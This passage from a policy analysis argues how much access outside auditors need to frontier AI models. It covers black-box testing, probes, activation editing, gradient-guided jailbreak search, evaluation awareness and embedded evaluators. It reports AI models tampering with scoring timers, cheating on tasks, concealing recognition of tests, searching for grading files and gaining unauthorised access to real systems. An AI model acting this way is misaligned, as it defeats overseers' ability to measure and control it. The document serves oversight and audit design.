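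A fixed order also has drawbacks. A provider may update its model while the Commission works through the earlier steps, and a compulsory dialogue could reveal what the Commission is looking for before testing begins.

### Evaluating a model and changing it

BSA's legal argument against letting officials modify a live model is that Article 92 "is an evaluation power, not an intervention power".

BSA is right to object to examiners modifying live models, since the Commission can use Article 93 if it wants a provider to change one. But examiners often have to change something to evaluate a model. Nanda's suggestions for better behavioural tests include editing a model's reasoning trace so that the model appears to have concluded that it is not being tested, and fine-tuning a model to be more truthful. A ban on all modification would therefore weaken the kind of testing that BSA prefers. The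 Commission could meet most of the objection by stating in each access decision that examiners may change only an isolated copy, on the provider's computers if necessary.

### When companies think outside assessment is useful

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models. According to its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an outside assessor can confirm a developer's own findings, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

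A reviewer may need only documents to check a developer's tests. The reviewer could notice, for instance, that a hacking exercise measures skill at puzzles rather than the ability to attack real systems, or that a bioweapons test measures general knowledge of microbiology. Other assessors repeat the developer's tests, which sometimes exposes errors in the original work or shows that a small change in a prompt alters the result.

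The Forum wants the scope of an assessment to depend mainly on how close the model is to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. A few targeted checks may be enough for a model far below the threshold, while a model near or above it may also need independent testing. The Forum considers assessment more useful when the safeguards are new or the subject is highly specialised or classified. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that weights and training data should be protected, though it accepts that a version of the model with limited safety training may help with some tests.

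An authority could not adopt this approach unchanged, because the developer decides when to call in an assessor and how deep the assessment should go. The developer bases those decisions partly on its own estimate of how dangerous the model is, which an outsider needs to check. The Forum says its report does not cover assessments of regulatory compliance.

### Whether the documents are complete

Behavioural oversight assumes that the provider's documents are complete and that a model behaves the same way under test as in use. The Forum concedes that documents describe a system's intended design rather than how it operates in practice.

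Supporters can answer that providers have strong reasons to be truthful. They can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the European Commission's implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen a case it closed on the basis of such information. CCIA Europe wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence.

Penalties deter a dishonest provider only if it expects to be caught. API tests could expose a false claim about which requests a model refuses, but would seldom expose a false account of how the provider trained the model. An honest provider can also leave out a fault it has never found, and the threat of a fine will not make the provider more likely to know about it.

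### Whether a model behaves the same way under test

A model that hides a dangerous objective during a test can produce the same results as a model with no such objective. This is Seth and Sankarapu's main objection to relying on behaviour.

Suppose an authority thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. A model with one would pass the authority's tests 20 per cent of the time, and a harmless model would always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it has a hidden objective falls to about 2 per cent:

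(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02

But if a model with a hidden objective can detect tests and always behaves well in them, it passes every time. The chance then stays at 10 per cent, however many tests the authority runs.

One answer is to make tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model counted the misbehaviour in the replies. After release, they checked their predictions against what the new model did with real users.

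During testing, the models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as they did in real use. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. It was less accurate on the exact rates, and overall it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It also predicted that 1.7 in 100,000 replies would involve "calculator hacking", in which a model makes a pointless web search as if using a calculator, but the real figure was 35.2.

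Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method without seeing internals. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to predict how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real use. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 3.6 when the judge could read the reasoning traces and 4.0 when it could not. This is good evidence that behavioural tests can work without reasoning traces for many ordinary faults. Removing the traces increased the error most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. Errors were also about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out longer tasks.

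Even a realistic test can miss rare faults. A tester who runs 100,000 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault only if it occurs in at least about 0.003 per cent of conversations, which would mean 30,000 failures in a billion. Williams and colleagues accept that testers still need deliberately difficult prompts to find rare and severe faults.

Another answer is to keep checking after release. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that no regulator can foresee every setting where a model will work, or test it with tools that do not exist yet. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use, similar to how society regulates driving and medicine. This should work well for common faults that a provider can correct, but it would be too late to prevent a single catastrophic failure.

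Supporters also point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators accept safety cases. These are structured arguments that use test results and other evidence to show a product is safe enough. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet. Nobody can yet set comparable limits for an advanced AI model.

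Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that interpretability cannot yet prove the absence of a hidden objective either. They want trials of internal evidence and, if those fail, they want governments to narrow the safety claims that companies are asked to prove. A supporter of behavioural oversight could recommend narrowing the claims now, but governments would then have no assurance about hidden objectives.

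## The case for opening weights and activations to inspection

Supporters of white-box inspection want authorities to look inside models for hidden objectives. Casper and 20 colleagues made this case in 2024. As far as they knew, no outside audit of a leading company's private model had gone beyond its inputs, its outputs and a few documents. Companies had lobbied to keep it that way. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They worried that a weak audit could do harm by falsely reassuring regulators.

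### What an outside test leaves open

A test that finds no fault proves little, because auditors can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. Auditors have to choose prompts that seem relevant, so they will probably miss a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that someone planted in training. For example, an odd phrase might switch off the safeguards.

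Casper and colleagues add that a provider who knows the test questions can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often differ from what led to the answer.

An outsider also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, but a provider could fix this without opening the weights, by offering access to the model with the filter turned off. The distinction matters if a thief copies the weights, because the thief would not get the filter.

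The more ambitious claim is that white-box access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. The auditor can compare the answers given to conservatives and liberals without seeing inside the model, and may find no difference in the cases tried. An auditor with access to the activations can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do it, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally, and so can't tailor its answers to them.

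In practice the auditor could only show that the classifiers it tried had failed on the conversations it used. A capable model will also tend to represent a user's politics internally if the user mentions them. The classifier then succeeds, but the auditor still has to find out what the model does with the information. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody could yet explain in detail how a leading model works.

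### Four methods and the access they need

**Gradient-guided search** looks for prompts that make a model fail. In a typical version, the auditor takes a request that the model should refuse, adds a string of meaningless tokens, and measures how likely the model is to start complying. The gradient then gives an estimate of how much a different token would help:

change in score ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

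Here e_old and e_new are the lists of numbers representing the current token and its replacement, g is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If g is (2, −1) and the swap changes the token's numbers by (0.4, −0.2), the estimated gain is 2 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1. The software makes this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, runs the model on the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The final string often looks like gibberish, and a person writing test prompts would be very unlikely to think of it.

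Outsiders can sometimes attack a model without access to its gradients. They use the gradients of a model with public weights to find a string that works as an attack, then try it on the private model. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. This shows that gradients are useful, but also that an auditor can sometimes use another model's gradients instead.

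Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that safety training has hidden. The auditor trains a copy of the model on a few examples of the task. If the copy quickly becomes good at it, the ability was probably there already. Training on too many examples may teach the model something new, so a comparison with a weaker model is useful. The auditor doesn't need to hold the weights to do this. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was already letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API.

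**Probes** need activations and labelled examples. For instance, the auditor runs the model on honest and dishonest statements and trains the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. A simple probe computes a score v · a + c, where a is the list of activations and v and c are learned during training. The auditor then applies the probe to new conversations.

Probes could be particularly useful for measuring evaluation awareness. Auditors could instead ask the model whether a conversation looks like a test, but as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question itself may make the model suspect that it is being tested.

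A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not be using it. To find out, the auditor can **change the activations** partway through a run:

a′ = a − αv

The pattern v is the one the probe found, and α sets the size of the change. If v tracks the model's recognition that it is being tested, the auditor can weaken that signal and repeat the test. More misbehaviour the second time would suggest that the model's earlier good behaviour partly depended on knowing it was being watched. The auditor should also try changes of the same size in random directions, because any large disturbance can make a model behave oddly.

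| Method | Access needed | What the auditor changes | What it can show | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | Gradients for chosen prompts | Only the prompt | Some prompt defeats the safeguards | Whether a failed search missed one |
| Probe | Activations for chosen prompts | Nothing | The model registers something, such as being tested | Whether the model acts on it |
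| Changing activations | Permission to read and edit activations during a run | That run only | The model's behaviour depends on the signal | Whether the edit had side effects |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train a copy | The copy's weights | The model has an ability it normally conceals | Whether the training created the ability |

An authority that may only read a model's internals can use the first two methods. It could discover that a model recognises tests, but would struggle to establish whether this affects the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning requires a separate copy. The altered copy's behaviour is good evidence of what a thief could make the model do, but weaker evidence of how the version that customers use behaves.

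### Versions without safety mitigations

In the Future of Life Institute's submission to the Commission, Uuk supported access to the weights, arguing that API tests alone cannot identify some systemic risks. He wanted the Commission to test the model both with and without its safety mitigations. Tests without them show the most the model can do, and tests with them show how much risk remains.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from April 2025, describes how versions of the models answered long questions about creating biological threats. The versions OpenAI planned to release consistently refused to help with operational planning. Versions trained only to be helpful scored above 20 per cent in every category and seemed able to combine information on all five stages of creating a threat. An auditor who could test only the release versions would have learned that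 the safeguards worked on those questions, but very little about what the models knew.

The provider's own unrestricted version of a model is more reliable for testing than one an auditor makes by fine-tuning, because poor fine-tuning may damage the model's abilities and make it look safer than it is. Requesting this version also asks less of the provider than requesting the weights, because an auditor can test it through an ordinary API.

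### METR's evaluation of o3, and its access since

Uuk's main example is METR's evaluation of o3. METR spent 15 days testing early checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, and had a subset of OpenAI's internal results. It found o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1 per cent of attempts. On one task, making a piece of software run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for instance by interfering with the timer.

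A model that games a test to get a high score might also sandbag, or deliberately score low. METR noticed no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but warned that sandbagging would not necessarily show up there. In the passages Uuk quotes, METR called its setup "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and said it had "limited access to information" that mattered for interpreting the results.

The auditors clearly said here that limited access weakened their conclusions. Their statement supports opening the weights less clearly, although Uuk uses it to argue for that. According to OpenAI's summary, reliably detecting sandbagging would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. METR could begin that analysis with reasoning traces, which are much less dangerous to share than weights.

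METR's evaluation of GPT-5 a few months later supports the smaller request. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The checklist answers also increased METR's confidence in its measurements.

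By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company (METR, 2026). METR still could not robustly measure the model's abilities because the model cheated so often. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.

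METR also worried that future models might learn to evade monitoring, which would make them look better behaved. It said that traditional evaluations before release could not check for this, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems". Those systems include more than the model, so outsiders would probably also need to see how a company monitors its models and responds to what it finds.

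Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) could see the model's reasoning through an API for ten business days. Anthropic also supplied its scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to what its employees have. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company shared a private version of the report and much other non-public data.

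Most of these additions were reasoning traces, documents and unrestricted versions, rather than weights or activations. They considerably improved METR's work, so the o3 case does not show that auditors always need white-box access.

### When a model doesn't mention the test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that reasoning traces may not be enough because models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate of this evaluation awareness at 1 to 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Some models searched for the files that would be used to grade them.

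Apollo ran into this problem in January 2026, when it tested two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6. A LessWrong post by Ivanov quotes Anthropic's account. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it was being tested, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal signals of being tested, it saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Ivanov guesses that Apollo lacked the access to do the same.

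In that case, the model at least wrote down its suspicions. A later model might recognise a test without showing it in its reasoning. When Anthropic analysed the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of evaluation awareness about eight times as often as the model mentioned being tested. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to activations as well as raw reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safety mitigations. If a company has a tool for suppressing a model's awareness of tests, these evaluators should be able to use an equivalent through a connection to the model.

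Apollo would make activations available by default wherever anyone can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely mentions tests. This follows from its argument, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. But almost any advanced model would meet this condition, so it does little to limit access. Apollo would also benefit from the change, because it carries out these evaluations. Three of Casper's co-authors on the 2024 paper worked there.

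Apollo's best proposal is to give outside evaluators access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators had, unless the company could show that the outside evaluators didn't need it or that an alternative worked as well. A company could not easily call a method impractical after using it on the same model. But this rule alone would reward companies that never look inside their models, so Apollo is right to ask for a minimum level of access too.

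### Skill, computing power and time

Access is of little use to an auditor who lacks the skill, computers or time to use it. Casper and colleagues agree that white-box access is not sufficient for a rigorous audit. They quote Anthropic, which said of an early evaluation by METR that it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods. Anthropic also said that most of the expertise in getting the best performance from models was inside AI companies.

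When METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices in 2026, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, argues that Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre all lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Uuk wanted the EU to match the length of each evaluation to the model's complexity and risk.

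The Commission can appoint outside experts where it lacks skills, but few people are qualified and many of them work for providers. Uuk proposed that until August 2028 experts could come straight from a provider, as long as they cut their ties to it. After that, a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. Uuk's compromise is reasonable given the shortage, but it would make the experts least independent during the first evaluations, when the Commission is setting precedents.

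Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which companies hesitate to show sensitive material to outsiders who have no proven method, and outsiders can't develop a method without seeing the material. Apollo suggests practising on an old training run, where a leak would do less commercial damage. A company could also share only the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Outside evaluators could then apply the lessons at several companies.

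The provider's engineers could help with the remaining gaps by supplying computing power and setting up experiments. Casper and colleagues think auditors should be able to ask for this help, but warn that a developer with too much influence over an audit would undermine its independence. An authority could avoid this problem during basic training by having its examiners use models whose weights are already public, and ask for a provider's help only once they know which experiments they want to run.

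## The case for graded access and evaluators working inside companies

Some claims about a model need far more evidence than others. An auditor can check whether a model refuses a request by making the request. But if the provider claims that nothing in training rewarded the model for deceiving people, the auditor can't verify that by questioning the model, and will need training records and probably some early checkpoints. Supporters of graded access want auditors to get as much access as they need to check each claim, but no more.

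They don't call for opening everything every time, because deep access takes a lot of work even if nothing leaks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a provider's staff have to set up the safeguards, and some companies may have nobody who has done this before. An auditor who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. On the other hand, deeper access can spare a provider a false alarm, because auditors who can rerun a test and see how the company ran its own are less likely to exaggerate a danger.

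Providers accept at least part of this view. OpenAI considers an evaluation report most useful if it specifies which claim the evaluation was meant to test. A reader can then judge whether the evaluator had enough access to test it.

### Three levels of access to a model

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". None of these phrases specifies what a company should hand over. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each phrase.

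| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit | Phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

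The information can include details of the training data, the provider's own test results and its safeguards. Auditors also need time to design and debug new tests, so one with white-box access for three days may well learn less than one with black-box access for a month. Outside evaluators have had anywhere from no time before a release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

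The levels are useful shorthand in negotiations, but they combine things that a provider can give separately. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risks used an unpublished company report but had no access to a model, so it doesn't fit any of the three levels. Evaluators would tell readers more by listing model access, information and time individually.

It is also unclear who should pick the level. Somebody has to decide that a new model poses a low risk, and so needs only AL1, before any outsider has examined it. If the provider decides, it chooses how closely others will look at its model, which was also the problem with the Frontier Model Forum's approach. Tying access to claims partly solves this, because a provider that makes a strong claim has to accept the access needed to check it, however safe it believes the model to be. The provider could respond by claiming less, so the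 method works best with a list of claims that every provider has to make.

### Four levels of confidence in a company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026, grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The audits cover the whole company, including its security, computers and decision-making, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never sold.

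AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for every company with a frontier model. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and considers risks across the organisation. An auditor at AAL-3 would assume still less, and one at AAL-4 could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level.

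An audit can do well on one of the two scales and badly on the other. Suppose a provider gives an auditor full white-box access (AL3) to a model that differs slightly from the one its own engineers use. The auditor may do excellent work on the wrong model. To rule this out, the auditor would have to check how the company stores, labels and runs its models, which is part of assurance about the company.

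*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that the company monitors all internal use of its models would lapse once a new team started running agents on an unmonitored system. This is sensible, since an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days, but it only works if someone tells the auditor about the new team, and an auditor who left months earlier would probably not hear of it.

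Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, helped write the paper. All three organisations now work as embedded evaluators, so they have relevant experience, and they also stand to grow if governments and companies adopt the proposal.

### Which level would show that a model doesn't sabotage tests?

The claim "this model does not sabotage tests" would be false if the model sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) or tampered with the scoring, as o3 did in METR's tests.

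An auditor with AL1 access can catch clumsy sabotage. In a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random will get about 25 right. It would get 5 or fewer right less than once in a million tests, so a model with that score has almost certainly recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them. A more careful model would aim for about 25, the same score as guessing.

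At AL2 the auditor may be able to see how likely the model was to choose each option. If the correct answer is a close second on many questions, the model can probably answer more of them correctly than its score suggests. The auditor can also compare its results with the provider's. If the model got 60 questions right when the provider tested it and 25 when the auditor did, the difference needs to be explained.

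With AL3 access, the auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model on a few answered questions, or weaken the internal signals that it is being tested. If fine-tuning raised the model's score from 25 to 70, that would point to a hidden ability, particularly if a weaker model given the same training reached only 30. An auditor therefore needs AL3 access to support a claim that a model does not sabotage tests. AL1 might be enough if the provider claimed only that nobody had seen any sabotage so far.

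Even at AL3 the auditor learns only about the tests it ran itself, while the claim also covers the provider's tests during development. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is useful here, because it divides a broader claim into parts. Apollo is concerned with subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Sabotaging a safety test would be one example. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

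1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

Access to the finished model mainly helps an auditor check the second claim. To check the first, they need training data, records of what the provider rewarded, and checkpoints. To check the third, they need logs of the company's internal use, and for the fourth, raw reasoning traces and the company's monitoring systems. Checking the full claim therefore requires something like AL3 access to the model and an AAL-2 audit of the company. If the auditor suspects that the company has edited its logs, only an AAL-4 audit would be enough, and nobody can offer one yet.

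The volume of logs makes the third claim especially hard to check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests, which found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, and they contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2 per cent), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

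METR's request thus exposed a gap in the company's search before METR had read anything. The search also relied on a review by Claude, which is not fully independent evidence about whether Claude undermines oversight. An outsider could help with this weakness.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that all embedded evaluations try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, and that evaluators publish the results. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on what the company does next.

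A set list of claims stops a company from choosing only easy ones. But an auditor who has searched the logs can truthfully report only that a particular method found nothing in certain records up to a certain date, which is a narrower claim than "never attempted". An authority should ask for the narrower claim and be suspicious of anything broader.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside AI companies instead of being handed a finished model, for three reasons. First, a misaligned model might do harm during internal use, long before its release, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Third, a finished model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo says that testing a finished model could not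 have caught the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face.

METR's risk exercise of February and March 2026 already looked at companies more than at single models. The four participating companies gave METR access to their best internal models, raw reasoning traces, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals that don't depend on model releases. This is useful because the riskiest period may come when a powerful model exists only inside the company.

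In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team at Anthropic has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish.

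OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

| Evaluator and company | Staff | Duration | What the evaluator can see | What the company can redact | Publication delay |
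|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing | Internal tools and systems, with access similar to an employee's | Some sensitive information | – |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, test results, monitoring systems | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request one |
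| METR at OpenAI | – | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information | OpenAI may request one |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | 6 weeks | A handful of models, raw reasoning traces, selected alignment tests, past transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally | OpenAI may request one |
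| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | Model internals, through Goodfire's own interpretability software | Confidential information | OpenAI may request one |

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose main job is to analyse the model's internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an authority could not treat it as an independent audit.

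Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only on released models. If Apollo is right that internal use carries some of the gravest risks, this restriction will keep findings relevant to those risks from the public. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will at least read them.

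Publication delays can be reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly give companies this time so that criminals can't exploit an unrepaired flaw. That reason is weaker when an assessor finds that a company's monitoring misses things or that its tests are poor. A long delay could then let the company release the model before the warning is published.

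#### Narrower than promised

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but he thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees on the facts and describes its access as not comparable to "employee-level" access.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

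OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The company also has a process for confirming things that assessors learn informally. Apollo may publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

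If access should match the claim, a narrow scope can be appropriate. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, and can do much of that without reading Slack. But the criticism is fair for Apollo's claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. Employees may have noticed odd behaviour that isn't in the logs, or know of a system that the monitoring doesn't cover. An evaluator who can approach only approved people is less likely to hear about either, and an employee with something embarrassing to report may not want OpenAI involved.

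#### Minimum conditions

OpenAI is right that the field lacks settled standards, but the AI Evaluator Forum has made a start with AEF-1, a standard that sets out "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is the principle of graded access, but it leaves open how much access is sufficient, so a company and an evaluator can agree on very little and still claim to meet the standard.

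AEF-1 is more useful as a format for disclosure. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under. It will also report what further access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If every evaluator did the same, an authority could compare what each company had refused to show.

### When private evidence changed the verdict

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a public version and a fuller internal one, which Jurkovic and colleagues read for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, but they thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave little credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

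The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had only the public version would therefore have overrated one of the main safeguards.

The correction came from reading examples in a document, which is about the easiest kind of access to provide, and didn't require weights or activations. But a review based on one document is limited, because METR had to rely on Anthropic to choose and describe the examples. METR was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

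METR investigated in more depth over the following weeks and again reached a mixed verdict. Using a private version of the risk report and extensive other data, it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In the accompanying assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible, since methods for speeding up AI research are valuable to a rival and perhaps dangerous to spread. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to put it together. Another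 expert might interpret it differently, but the redactions keep outside experts from examining it.

An authority could solve this without publishing anything by requiring the company to give it the unredacted assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar arrangement. Full reports would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

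### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluator

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. It has too few staff and too many ties to the company, Gyges says, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have to step aside. Because that standard would be hard to meet in AI safety, a small field in which many specialists have worked together, evaluators should at least disclose such ties.

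Financial ties can create further problems. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it examines if that company might one day buy it, even if the evaluator has refused once.

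Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. People who will handle secrets need some screening, but an independent body could do it just as well and would have less reason to reject a known critic.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors be required to disclose financial relationships, and that staff wait for a period before moving between an auditor and an AI company. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also recommends a nonprofit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the accounting firms that audit American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

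A company can still end the arrangement. An evaluator who expects to need access again next year may soften a harsh report, perhaps without noticing. Disclosure rights help a little. METR, Apollo and Transluce can each explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions, and a company that suddenly dismissed its evaluators would attract suspicion.

Gyges goes too far in dismissing the results. If METR merely did what Anthropic wanted, it would hardly have called the company's evidence "far from adequate" or suggested that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. But Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic act on either finding. It can inform the public and the authorities, who then have to act if the company does not.

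### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners who work inside large banks, as Amodei did when he made his pledge. The working arrangements are similar, since in both cases outsiders sit among the staff, read internal documents and return day after day.

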